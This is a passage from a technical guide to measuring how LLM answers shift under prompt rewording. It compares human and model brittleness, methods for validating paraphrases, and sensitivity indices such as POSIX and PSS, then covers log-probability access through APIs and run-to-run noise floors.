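If people also answer differently after a rewording, the rewording may have changed the task. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave the same prompt variants to models and human annotators. They sorted the changes in advance by whether they expected them to affect people's answers. The "neutral" changes, which they expected to have no effect, included typos, synonyms, punctuation and the order of the answer labels. The "sensitive" changes included new labels, added definitions and requests for an explanation.

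Five open models rated texts for offensiveness and politeness, detected irony and named emotions. Each model answered every combination of text and prompt 100 times, with sampling at a temperature of 0.6. The human study covered two of these tasks, offensiveness and emotion, using the original prompt and nine variants for each. Ten annotators in the United States answered each combination of text and prompt. Nobody saw more than one prompt per task, so people could not notice the rewording and try to be consistent. The human study cost £2,400.

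The researchers compared answers before and after a change using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between two distributions that is zero if they are identical. The table's model columns give the lowest and highest values among the five models, and a dagger marks changes that moved people's answers significantly at the 5 per cent level.

| Change to the prompt | Offensiveness, people | Offensiveness, models | Emotion, people | Emotion, models |
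|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels in a different order | 0.32 † | 0.18–0.48 | 0.29 | 0.12–0.25 |
| "and" for "or" before the last label | 0.31 | 0.03–0.10 | 0.32 | 0.02–0.04 |
| Misspelt labels | 0.29 | 0.09–0.51 | 0.34 † | 0.14–0.35 |
| Labels in capitals | 0.30 | 0.11–0.45 | 0.32 | 0.04–0.20 |
| Labels replaced by similar ones | 0.33 † | 0.19–0.45 | 0.44 † | 0.35–0.48 |
| Seven-point scale for five labels | 0.35 † | 0.35–0.57 | – | – |
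| Added definitions | 0.33 † | 0.16–0.33 | 0.30 | 0.08–0.13 |
| Request for a confidence score | 0.33 † | 0.19–0.43 | 0.31 | 0.09–0.22 |
| Request for an explanation | – | – | 0.32 | 0.11–0.23 |
| Request to be careful | 0.30 | 0.04–0.15 | 0.34 † | 0.04–0.09 |

The divergence depended more on the wording change for models than for people. Its standard deviation across changes was 0.14 for models and 0.03 for people. The average divergence was higher for people (0.32) than for models (0.22), but this doesn't show that people are more sensitive. With only ten human answers per text, two groups given the same prompt would differ a good deal by chance. Replacing "or" with "and" can hardly matter to anyone, yet the human divergence for that change was still about 0.31.

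Li and colleagues conclude that typos and reversed labels affect people less than models. But each change had a significant effect on people in one of the two tasks. Reversing the scale from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive" changed the ratings, and misspelling nearly all the emotion labels changed the choice of emotion. One of the misspellings turned "pride" into "pried", a different English word. The evidence for the reversed-label effect is weaker. It only just reached significance, as did the effect of the request to be careful, and with 18 tests at the 5 per cent level, about one would be significant by chance. The tests also treat the texts as independent, although each annotator rated 20 of them.

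Replacing the emotion labels with near-synonyms, such as "confidence" for "trust" and "monotony" for "boredom", shifted people's answers more than any other change, and shifted models' answers about as much. A tester using a thesaurus might have counted these replacements as keeping the meaning, but the people choosing between the labels evidently understood them differently. "Ladder of necessities" may also have changed the meaning, though nobody in this study saw that question. The only synonym change people saw outside the labels was "and" for "or", so the study can't show how they would react to ordinary synonyms in a question.

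Human answers are useful but inconclusive evidence of whether a variant keeps the meaning. Reversing a list of labels doesn't change its truth conditions, yet people still reacted to it, as they do to the order of options in surveys. If people react to a change, the tester should re-examine the variant before attributing the effect to a fault in the model. Sensitivity to form is the more likely explanation when a change affects models' answers but not people's, as with capitalised labels in the offensiveness task.

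### Checking the variants

Many testers now have a language model write their variants, and the wording of that request is the first safeguard against changes in meaning. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) asked a model for five paraphrases of each question that preserved the meaning and avoided negations, since a misplaced "not" reverses a question. Avoiding negations works less well when the original question contains one, such as "Which of these is not a mammal?", because removing it requires more rewording.

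A list of protected terms would have prevented the Maslow problem. Before rewording a prompt, the tester marks the expressions that must not change, such as technical terms, proper names, numbers, units, code, negations, and words like "all", "only" and "at least". In multiple-choice tests, it is safest to reword only the question and leave the answer options unchanged. But with these limits, the variants cover fewer of the ways people write.

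Human review is the most direct check. Reviewers should see only the two texts, without the model's answers, so that a surprising answer doesn't influence their judgement. When *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a benchmark for scientific data analysis, audited 50 paraphrases from each of three models, the results varied widely:

| Model that wrote the paraphrases | Same meaning | Unambiguous | Fluent |
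|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62% | 68% | 96% |
| Qwen3 4B | 78% | 80% | 94% |

Gemma's paraphrases were almost always fluent, but more than a third changed the meaning. A tester who skims for odd sentences would miss most of these errors. With only fifty pairs, the estimates are rough, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for GPT-OSS 20B runs from about 86 to 99 per cent. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), annotators assessed 4,452 paraphrases from two models. Quality varied even among the five candidates written for the same input, so a model's output still needs filtering after the model has been approved.

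For large sets, an automatic filter can do the first round. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, describe a procedure that a tester can copy:

1. GPT-4.1-mini writes several paraphrases of each question.
2. A word count removes paraphrases that share 80 per cent or more of their words with the original, relative to the shorter text, because they barely reword it.
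3. GPT-4.1-mini judges whether each remaining paraphrase asks for exactly the same information.
4. A separate classifier checks for entailment in both directions, meaning that each text must follow from the other, with a score of at least 0.75.
5. People review a sample of the surviving pairs.

The entailment check has to run both ways to catch lost information. "Jupiter is the most massive planet" entails "Jupiter is a planet", but the reverse doesn't hold, so a one-way check could pass a paraphrase that had dropped a condition. Entailment classifiers learn mostly from pairs of statements and may be less reliable on questions. In the third step, a model that checks its own paraphrases may repeat the errors it made when writing them, which makes the separate classifier and the human sample more important.

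Annotators reviewed about 1,250 question pairs and agreed that the two questions had the same meaning in 92 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. Yet some models got a different result with the original wording than with most of the paraphrases on more than 20 per cent of a dataset's questions, while average accuracy typically changed by 0 to 5 points. Faghih and colleagues repeated the check with several stricter judges and reached the same conclusions, so changes in meaning are unlikely to explain most of the effect.

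Even a small error rate matters when each question has many variants. If 5 per cent of paraphrases are faulty and a question has five of them, the chance that at least one is faulty is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. If a measure counts a question as unstable when any two variants disagree, faulty paraphrases could distort the result for all of the affected questions. A measure based on the majority answer is less affected, since one faulty paraphrase rarely changes the majority.

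### Edits that should change the answer

These checks don't measure how many faulty variants each one misses, so a tester can add a control set of edits that deliberately change the meaning. In the planet question, replacing "largest" with "second-largest" changes the correct option from Jupiter to Saturn. Other controls could add or remove a "not", change a number, or replace a technical term with a loose synonym.

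Running the controls through the filter gives its error rate. Suppose that 38 per cent of candidate paraphrases have changed the meaning, as in the audit of Gemma, and that the filter accepts 90 per cent of the good ones. If it also accepts 30 per cent of the controls, then out of 100 candidates about 56 good and 11 faulty ones get through, and 17 per cent of the final set is faulty. If it accepts only 5 per cent of the controls, the faulty share falls to about 3 per cent. The estimate holds only if the controls resemble the paraphrasing model's real mistakes, because a filter that catches every added "not" may still accept a faulty paraphrase such as "Ladder of necessities".

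The model should also be tested on the controls. A model that answered "B" to every question would never change its answer after a rewording, so it would appear perfectly insensitive if only its answers were compared. The control with "second-largest" reveals this failure, because the correct answer changes to D. For a fair comparison, the controls should change about as much text as the edits that keep the meaning. Replacing "largest" with either "greatest" or "second-largest" changes one word of the question, so if "greatest" shifts the log probability of "B" almost as much as "second-largest" does, the model is responding to something other than the meaning.

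## Choosing a measure of the shift

Once the variants have passed their checks, the tester needs a number to summarise how the model behaves across the wordings of each question. Some indices use the scores, some the answers and some accuracy, so the choice of index can change which of two models appears more sensitive. In the formulas below, x_1 to x_N are N wordings of one question, and y_i is the model's reply to wording x_i.

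### Measures of the scores

The log-probability shift measures the change in a single token's log-probability. In the first section's example, the shift for B from P1 to P2 is −0.47. With more than two wordings, a tester can average the absolute shift over all pairs, so that rises and falls don't cancel. The three pairs among P1, P2 and P3 give 0.47, 0 and 0.47, an average of 0.31. The average doesn't show which option gained the probability B lost.

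POSIX, the index that Chatterjee and colleagues proposed, follows whole replies. The model first replies to every wording. The tester then computes how probable each reply is under each of the other wordings, and compares that with its probability under its own wording:

ψ = 1 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ_i Σ_j (1 / L_j) × | log p(y_j | x_i) − log p(y_j | x_j) |

Here L_j is the number of tokens in reply y_j. A model's POSIX score on a dataset is the average of ψ over all questions.

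For P1, P2 and P3, the replies under greedy decoding are B, A and B, each one token long. B's log probability is −0.494 under P1 and P3 and −0.965 under P2. A's is −1.494 under P1 and P3 and −0.765 under P2. The six terms are:

| Reply | Shift under the second wording | Shift under the third wording |
|---|---|---|
| B, from P1 | 0.471 (P2) | 0 (P3) |
| A, from P2 | 0.729 (P1) | 0.729 (P3) |
| B, from P3 | 0 (P1) | 0.471 (P2) |

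They add up to 2.40, and dividing by 6 gives 0.40. The score is higher than the 0.31 for B alone because POSIX also includes the shift in A, the model's answer under P2.

POSIX can be computed without correct answers and for replies of any length. Because it divides by length, the same shift counts for less in a longer reply. If a rewording shifts only the first token of a reply, by 1.0, the term is 0.20 for a reply of five tokens and 0.03 for one of thirty. The index also has no upper limit, so a few replies that are almost impossible under other wordings can dominate an average. The number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of wordings, so 21 wordings require 420 comparisons per question.

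### Measures of the answers

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, a framework for evaluating prompt sensitivity, introduced PromptSensiScore, or PSS. It compares how good the replies are. Let Y(x_i) be 1 if the reply to wording x_i is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For tasks without a correct answer, Y is a quality score between 0 and 1 from a judge, usually another language model. For one question,

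S = Σ_{i<j} | Y(x_i) − Y(x_j) | / (N(N − 1) / 2)

and PSS is the average of S over all questions. With right-or-wrong scoring, S is the share of pairs of wordings in which one reply is right and the other wrong. The model answers the example question correctly under P1 and P3 but not under P2, so two of the three pairs differ and S is 0.67.

If k of the N replies are correct, the formula reduces to k(N − k) / (N(N − 1) / 2). One failure among twelve wordings gives 11 / 66, or 0.17, and three failures give 0.41. The maximum for one question is 0.55 with twelve wordings and 0.67 with three, which the example reaches. Zhuo and colleagues generally regard a model as highly robust if its PSS is below 0.1. A model tested with twelve wordings would score 0.1 if it failed under exactly one wording on 60 per cent of the questions and never changed on the rest.

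PSS ignores a change from one wrong answer to another, so a model that fails under every wording gets zero, the best possible score. Accuracy also limits PSS. With twelve wordings, the maximum PSS for a model with average accuracy a is 2a(1 − a) × 12/11. At 96 per cent accuracy the maximum is 0.084, so the model counts as robust however its errors are distributed.

A measure that needs no answer key comes from Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, who study classification, where a model picks one of C labels for each text. They average the model's predictions over the wordings and compute the entropy of the result, which is zero when all the weight falls on one label and highest when the labels share it equally:

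sensitivity = −Σ_c q(c) ln q(c) / ln C

Here q(c) is the average probability of label c. Errica and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so in effect q(c) is the share of wordings under which the model picks c. For P1, P2 and P3, the shares are one third for A and two thirds for B, so the sensitivity is 0.637 / 1.386 = 0.46.

When applied to the model's full probabilities, the formula mixes uncertainty about the answer with sensitivity to the wording. P1 and P3 have identical probabilities, so rewording one as the other doesn't change them, yet their average distribution scores 0.76. Dividing by ln C also complicates comparisons between tasks, because an even split between two labels scores 1 when there are two labels and 0.26 when there are fourteen.

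Errica and colleagues' second score, consistency, compares two texts, s and t, that have the same correct label:

consistency = 1 − ½ Σ_c | q_s(c) − q_t(c) |

Suppose the model labels one text correctly under 20 of 30 wordings and another under 29, and always gives the same wrong label otherwise. The share of wordings that produce each label differs by 0.3 between the two texts, so the consistency is 0.7. Consistency shows whether rewordings cause similar mistakes across texts of one kind. Similar mistakes suggest a fault that a better prompt could fix. A high value doesn't by itself mean that the model is doing well, because a model that always picks the same label has a consistency of 1, and one that guesses at random under each wording has a consistency of about 1.

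### Two changes that the indices treat differently

Suppose two wordings produce logits (1.0, 2.0, 0, 0) and (1.0, 4.0, 0, 0). The model answers B under both, but B's probability is 0.61 under the first and 0.92 under the second. Its log probability rises from −0.494 to −0.083, so both POSIX terms and their average are 0.41.

| Measure | P1, P2 and P3 | The two wordings that both give B |
|---|---|---|
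| Average size of the log-probability shift for B | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| POSIX score for the question | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| PSS for the question | 0.67 | 0 |
| Sensitivity, from the chosen answers | 0.46 | 0 |

POSIX gives the two sets almost the same sensitivity score, although the answer changes in one set and only the answer's probability rises in the other. PSS counts changes between right and wrong answers, and the entropy measure counts changes of answer, so neither registers the rise in probability from 0.61 to 0.92. That rise would matter to a program that accepts answers only above a probability of 0.8.

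### Measures of accuracy

Developers often have only one accuracy figure per template. Let a_t be the accuracy with template t, and let T be the number of templates. Spread is the gap between the best template and the worst:

spread = max a_t − min a_t

Chatterjee and colleagues credit this measure, spread, to a study of prompt formatting by Sclar and colleagues. Developers can use spread to see how much an unlucky choice of template could lower accuracy, but it tends to grow as templates are added, so it is hard to interpret without the number of templates. If accuracies follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, the expected spread is about 4.7 points with five templates and 7.5 with twenty.

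The standard deviation across templates uses every accuracy, with ā as their mean, and has no such tendency to grow:

standard deviation = √( Σ_t (a_t − ā)² / (T − 1) )

It describes typical variation, so it can hide one very bad template among many good ones. Changes on individual questions that cancel out don't affect either measure.

To find out whether a leaderboard depends on the template, a tester can compare the models' rankings. With M models and no ties, Kendall's tau is

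τ = 1 − 2 × (number of pairs that swap places) / (M(M − 1) / 2)

Kendall's tau compares only the order of the models, so it stays at 1 if every model loses 20 points. A swap between two models 0.1 points apart counts as much as a swap between two models 10 points apart. Tau also depends on which models are included. One swapped pair among three models gives 0.33, but the same swap gives 0.96 with seven more models that keep their ranks under both prompts.

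### Templates and paraphrases in the POSIX experiment

Chatterjee and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of four small open models: Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B. Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Developers have long since replaced these models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The researchers took prompts from MMLU and sampled 5,000 more from Alpaca, a collection of open-ended requests. They let the models write five tokens for each MMLU question and thirty for each Alpaca request.

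Each score was computed from the original prompt and twenty variants of one type. The template variants differed in details such as "Q:", "QUESTION:" or a tripled colon. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the paraphrases, and a program put spelling errors into one, two, four or eight tokens of the question.

On MMLU, the base version of Llama-3 8B had a POSIX score of 1.106 for template changes and 0.11 for paraphrases. On Alpaca, paraphrases had the larger effect, with a score of 0.249 compared with 0.150 for template changes. POSIX is an average logarithm per token, so a score of 1.106 means that changing the template typically multiplied or divided the reply's probability by about three per token. A score of 0.11 corresponds to a factor of only 1.12.

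Some of the template effect on MMLU may come from tokens after the answer. After giving its letter, a base model may start another question in the same format, and a continuation beginning with "Q:" is improbable under a template that uses "QUESTION:". Scoring the answer letter alone would test this. The different reply lengths also weaken Chatterjee and colleagues' conclusion that multiple-choice questions are more sensitive overall. They divide the shift by reply length, so a shift confined to the first tokens shrinks more in a thirty-token reply than in a five-token one.

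Instruction tuning had no uniform effect:

| Model | MMLU templates, base | MMLU templates, tuned | Alpaca paraphrases, base | Alpaca paraphrases, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 1.12 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3 8B | 1.11 | 1.05 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.22 | 1.46 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| OLMo 7B | 1.67 | 1.50 | 0.28 | 0.63 |

The tuned versions were less sensitive to templates on MMLU in three of the four families, but more sensitive to paraphrases on Alpaca in all four. On Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, tuning instead raised the template score in three families and lowered it for Mistral. The training data may matter more than whether a model is tuned. When Chatterjee and colleagues trained the Llama-2 base model on FLAN, a collection of tasks with many multiple-choice questions and templates, its template score on MMLU fell from 1.12 to 0.23.

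### Model size and added examples

Larger models do not consistently score better on either POSIX or PSS. On MMLU, with all types of prompt variant mixed, OLMo scored 0.60 with 1 billion parameters and 1.13 with 7 billion. Llama-2's score for the same mixture fell from 0.82 at 7 billion parameters to 0.68 at 13 billion, but its score for template variants rose slightly, from 1.12 to 1.16.

Zhuo and colleagues tested eight open models on four datasets: CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), ARC Challenge (science), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). They wrote twelve prompts by hand for each dataset. Three were plain, three gave the model a role, three added emotional encouragement and three specified the form of the output. The last three kinds add content, so they aren't pure rewordings.

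The largest Llama model tested, Llama3-70B-Instruct, had the lowest average PSS, but the next lowest scores came from models with only 7 and 8 billion parameters. Three Qwen1.5 models whose sizes differed by up to a factor of ten had similar scores. These results only weakly support the claim in the paper's abstract that larger models are more robust.

On HumanEval, two of the strongest commercial models of the time were more sensitive than a weaker open one:

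| Model | Average accuracy (%) | PSS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.78 | 0.15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.37 | 0.14 |
| Llama3-70B-Instruct | 70.83 | 0.07 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 57.88 | 0.15 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 54.73 | 0.10 |

All five scores are far below the maximums that the accuracies allow, so accuracy doesn't force this result. Zhuo and colleagues looked at individual problems and found that Llama3-70B tended to fail the hard ones under every prompt, while GPT-4o often solved them under some prompts. GPT-4o's higher PSS thus partly reflects problems that Llama3-70B couldn't solve under any prompt. Someone choosing between the two models should consider both accuracy and PSS.

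The experiments agree more closely that few-shot examples reduce sensitivity. In Chatterjee and colleagues' tests on MMLU, one solved example cut the Mistral base model's template score from 1.22 to 0.20, and a second and third did not lower it further. The tuned Mistral model's score fell much less, from 1.46 to 1.39 with one example and 1.10 with three. Zhuo and colleagues gave four Qwen1.5 models up to seven examples on CommonsenseQA and ARC Challenge. PSS fell for all four, most sharply with the first example, and additional examples helped the larger models more.

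### Judged replies and the model's confidence

Zhuo and colleagues also applied PSS to open-ended replies. They had two GPT-4 models reword every request in two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and the harder Arena Hard Auto, and had another GPT-4 model score the replies from 0 to 1. For comparison, they computed the average quality difference between replies from Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B.

On AlpacaEval, the PSS of five models ranged from 0.013 to 0.036, while the scores of the two Llama models differed by 0.167. On Arena Hard, the PSS ranged from 0.249 to 0.266, and the Llama scores differed by 0.275. Rewording a hard request therefore changed a reply's score almost as much as switching between a small model and a large one. Some of that change may come from the judge, which can give equally good replies different scores. Annotators also accepted only 88 to 92 per cent of the rewordings as having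 the same meaning.

To explain the differences between questions, Zhuo and colleagues measured the model's confidence, which they define as the probability of the most likely answer token, averaged over the wordings. For three models on CommonsenseQA, confidence was highest on questions with a low PSS. They conclude that prompt sensitivity essentially reflects the model's confidence.

The correlation would appear even if rewording moved the scores by the same amount on every question. Rewording P1 as P2 reduces B's lead over A by 1.2 logits, which is enough to change the answer. If B had started with a lead of 3.0, as with logits of (1.0, 4.0, 0, 0), the same reduction would leave B ahead, and PSS would count no change. Confidence therefore helps to predict which answers will change, but PSS can't show whether a confident model's scores shift less when the wording changes.

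The log-probability shift doesn't fully solve this problem either, because the same change in logits moves it less when the probability is near 1. If A's logit rises by 0.8 and B's falls by 0.4, as between P1 and P2, B's log probability drops by 0.47 from P1 but by only 0.12 from the more confident starting point. The lead itself, log p(B) − log p(A), is a better measure for this purpose because it falls by 1.2 in both cases.

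### Which commercial interfaces supply log probabilities

The log-probability shift and POSIX need the model's log probabilities. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can read them directly. Users of a commercial model have to get them through the API, the interface programs use to send prompts and receive replies. Developers of the newest models have restricted access to log probabilities.

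According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, programs can request log probabilities only if they set the reasoning effort to "none". Reasoning effort controls how much the model works through a problem before it replies. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna support "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so testers can't get log probabilities from those two. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer also reported that the list of log probabilities came back empty whenever the request prescribed a fixed output format.

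Even where log probabilities are available, they may not be enough to compute POSIX, which requires the probability of a reply under a different wording from the one that produced it. OpenAI returns log probabilities for the text that the model writes, and the model may not write a longer reply again when the wording changes. One-letter answers are easier to score. In the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user showed a working request for the 20 most likely tokens at each position from GPT-4.1 nano, an older model, which is enough if every answer letter is among the 20.

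Anthropic's compatibility layer lets programs written for OpenAI's interface use Claude models. *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese version of the documentation, lists the setting for log probabilities as ignored. The English version, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, states that the layer silently ignores most unsupported settings. A test program could therefore run without an error and return no log probabilities.

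Google added log probabilities to Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*). In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a forum user, J_Kvt, later reported getting none from either model in the title, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, another developer reported an error message that the Gemini 3 models did not support them, and someone replied that version 2.5 had lost them too. These are individual reports, and they conflict about version 2.5, so a tester should send a trial request before designing a study around log probabilities.

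### Measuring without log probabilities

A tester can estimate the probability of a short answer by sending the same prompt many times at temperature 1 and counting how often the answer appears. With 100 replies to P1 and 100 to P2, the estimated shift for B would have a standard error of about 0.15, compared with a true shift of −0.47. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 900 replies per wording. The method fails for rare answers, since an answer with a probability of 0.001 has a 90 per cent chance of never appearing in 100 replies.

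Answer-level measures usually need fewer replies, and under greedy decoding one per wording is enough in principle. But some of the newest models don't allow greedy decoding. Anthropic returns an error for temperatures below 1 on Claude 4.7 and later models, and OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever the model reasons. For these models, the tester must collect several replies per wording and use the most common one. Otherwise PSS and the entropy measure would include random differences between replies as well as the effects of the wording.

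Without an answer key, the tester can still use the entropy measure or count the share of pairs of wordings that lead to different answers. That share is 0.67 for P1, P2 and P3, the same as PSS, but it also counts changes from one wrong answer to another. Errica and colleagues used such a measure to improve a prompt. They had Llama-3-70B sort questions by the type of answer they ask for, using 30 wordings of the instructions, and ranked the questions by sensitivity. The ten most sensitive questions all asked for dates, as in "When was Hiroshima bombed?". After the researchers added a sentence explaining that dates belong to the class "Number", correct predictions for these ten rose from 152 to 259 out of 300.

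Low sensitivity doesn't guarantee correct answers, however. Errica and colleagues had Mixtral, another open model, judge how committed a speaker is to a statement. An instruction with detailed label descriptions lowered sensitivity from 0.203 to 0.013 and raised the F1 score, a measure of classification quality, from 0.672 to 0.788. Giving one example per label instead lowered sensitivity almost as much, to 0.017, but reduced F1 from 0.672 to 0.652.

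When there is an answer key, PSS only requires recording whether the model answers each wording correctly. Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, built a dataset of such records from 11,469 questions with nine rewordings each, and tested whether failures could be predicted without running every wording. The predictions were poor. When the researchers asked a Llama model whether it could answer each question from the trivia part of the dataset, it said yes to about 98 per cent of those it could answer, but just under half of all its yes answers were correct. A classifier trained on the data reached an accuracy of about 66 per cent.

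One of their examples shows why rewordings need to be checked for changes in meaning even when answers are recorded only as right or wrong. The original question asked at which city the Blue and White Niles meet, and the rewording asked for the "geographical location". The model answered the second version with "Sudan's confluence", which was marked wrong because the answer key listed Khartoum. But the new question no longer asks for a city, so the error is partly due to the rewording.

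### Measures by purpose

| Purpose | Measure | Answer key | Log probabilities | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track the score of one answer | Log-probability shift | Only to pick the correct option | Yes | All other tokens |
| Compare shifts in whole replies, including open-ended ones | POSIX | No | Yes, also for replies to other wordings | Whether the reply changes, and whether it is right |
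| Find out how often rewording changes success | PSS | Yes, or a judge | No | Changes from one wrong answer to another |
| Find unstable questions without an answer key | Sensitivity (entropy of the answers) | No | No | Changes in confidence, and whether answers are right |
| Find classes in which rewording causes different mistakes | Consistency | Yes | No | Whether the shared answers are right |
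| Estimate the cost of an unlucky template | Spread, with the number of templates | Yes | No | All templates between the best and the worst |
| Describe the typical variation of a benchmark result | Standard deviation across templates | Yes | No | Changes on single questions that cancel out |
| Check whether a ranking of models holds | Kendall's tau | Yes | No | The size of the changes in accuracy |

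## How large the shifts are, and how to tell them from noise

A model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. This variation is called the noise floor, and a tester might mistake it for prompt sensitivity. A rewording has a demonstrable effect only if the results vary by more than the noise floor.

### Why the same prompt can give different results

Random sampling is the most obvious cause of noise. At temperature 1, two replies to prompt P1 from the first section differ 56 per cent of the time. Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but repeated runs can still differ because rounding errors can vary between runs.

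Rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of addition. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, where adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 produces two different totals depending on which two the computer adds first. In a language model, the order depends on the type and number of processors and on how many prompts they handle at once. Commercial providers process requests from several users together, so a user may get a different reply to the same prompt because other users' requests have changed, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains.

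Yuan and colleagues ran four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. In one example, "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent in one run, but in another run "have" was slightly ahead, at 46.65 per cent to 46.64. The log probability of "know" fell by 0.06 without any change in wording. On that system, a shift of 0.06 between two wordings would be weak evidence of prompt sensitivity, while the shift of 0.47 from P1 to P2 would be clearly larger than this noise.

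The effect on accuracy was largest for small benchmarks and long replies. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Across the 12 set-ups, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME'24, a set of 30 mathematics competition problems, and 1.04 points on MATH500, which has 500 problems. Computing in a 32-bit format reduced these standard deviations to 0 and 0.12 points, but took about twice the memory and running time.

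The number format used in a model's calculations can also change its replies. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching from BF16 to another 16-bit format on the same hardware changed between 49 and 100 per cent of replies, depending on the model and task. Repeated runs in the same format gave identical replies. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the switch typically moved a logit by 0.026, so it changed a token mostly where two candidates had nearly equal scores. Among maths prompts whose replies changed, the leading token's median lead over the runner-up was about 0.00001 at the point where the replies first differed. In comparable prompts whose replies stayed the same, the median lead was 5.9.

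Longer replies have more such near-ties. If each token had a 0.1 per cent chance of changing, a 30-token reply would stay the same 97 per cent of the time, but a 5,000-token reply would do so less than 1 per cent of the time. A reply can change and still give the same result. In Du and colleagues' tests on Python problems, Qwen2.5-3B produced identical text under both formats for only 26.2 per cent of the problems, but the code had the same test outcome for 97.6 per cent.

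Sometimes the prompt changes without the tester noticing. *Dating the Model* (2026) describes system prompts that contain the current date, so a test repeated the next day uses a different prompt. When the date was held fixed, the model returned identical outputs in repeated runs. A tester should therefore save the full text that reaches the model, including anything the software adds.

### How much repeated runs vary

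In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), Atil, Aykent and colleagues ran five models ten times on eight tasks with settings meant to give the same output each time. Accuracy varied by up to 15 per cent between runs.

Five papers from 2026 give more recent figures from repeated runs of the same prompts. *Jais 3* presents a family of models centred on Arabic. *GateTruth* tests models on chip design, *HEPToolBench 1.2* on operating particle physics software, and *WatchPoint* on building websites. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, tests agents (models that use software tools over many steps) on fixing bugs in programs.

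| Evaluation | Tasks | Runs | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jais 3*, most variable benchmark | 100 | 3 | Average standard deviation of 3.1 points |
| *GateTruth*, three Claude models | 60 | 3 | Standard deviations of 0.73 to 2.53 points |
| *HEPToolBench 1.2*, ten locally run models | 31 | 5 | Standard deviation of up to 2.8 points |
| Bjarnason and colleagues, twelve set-ups | 500 | 10 | Gap of 2.2 to 6.0 points between best and worst run |
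| *WatchPoint*, one model | 980 | 2 | 11.5 per cent of tasks changed between pass and fail |

The first row is an extreme case, since almost 90 per cent of the *Jais 3* results varied by less than one point between runs. In the last row, the model's pass rate changed on 27 of 50 projects even though it ran at temperature 0.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation in Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, and in some set-ups the variation grew. It also affected performance. One agent based on DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, solved 31.4 per cent of tasks at temperature 1 but only 20.4 per cent at temperature 0. A tester who lowers the temperature just to get less variable results may therefore be measuring a configuration that nobody uses.

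Other tasks have a much lower noise floor. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, gave three commercially hosted models 150 requests that each required correct function calls (commands to another program). Over ten runs at temperature 0, only 0.7 to 2.7 per cent of the requests had results that changed between right and wrong. Noise floors differ enough between systems that a tester can't rely on one measured in someone else's experiment.

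### How chance makes the spread grow

A benchmark contains only some of the questions that someone could ask, so its result is an estimate. If a model's true accuracy is a and the benchmark has n independent questions, the standard error is

standard error = √(a(1 − a) / n)

For a true accuracy of 80 per cent and 500 questions, this gives 1.8 points. Suppose a tester draws a new set of 500 questions for each template, and the template makes no difference at all. The measured accuracies will still differ, and the expected spread between the best and the worst grows with the number of templates:

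| Number of templates | Expected spread from chance alone (points) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 4.2 |
| 12 | 5.8 |
| 20 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 9.0 |

A spread of 6 points across 12 templates would therefore be no evidence of prompt sensitivity. Using four times as many questions would halve the spread expected from noise to 2.9 points.

The standard deviation across templates also includes this noise, but a tester can subtract its variance because the variances of independent effects add. If the 12 accuracies have a standard deviation of 2.5 points and the noise has one of 1.8, the templates contribute about √(2.5² − 1.8²), or 1.7 points. If the observed standard deviation is below 1.8, the data show no template effect.

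Most testers use the same questions for every template, which reduces the noise in comparisons between templates. An unusually hard set of questions lowers every template's accuracy but has much less effect on the differences. The figures in the table are therefore too high for this design, which needs a paired test.

### Paired tests for reused questions

A paired test looks only at the questions on which the result changed. Let b be the number of questions that the model answers correctly only with the first template, and c the number it answers correctly only with the second. If neither template is better, the changes should go in both directions about equally often. McNemar's test measures the imbalance:

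χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

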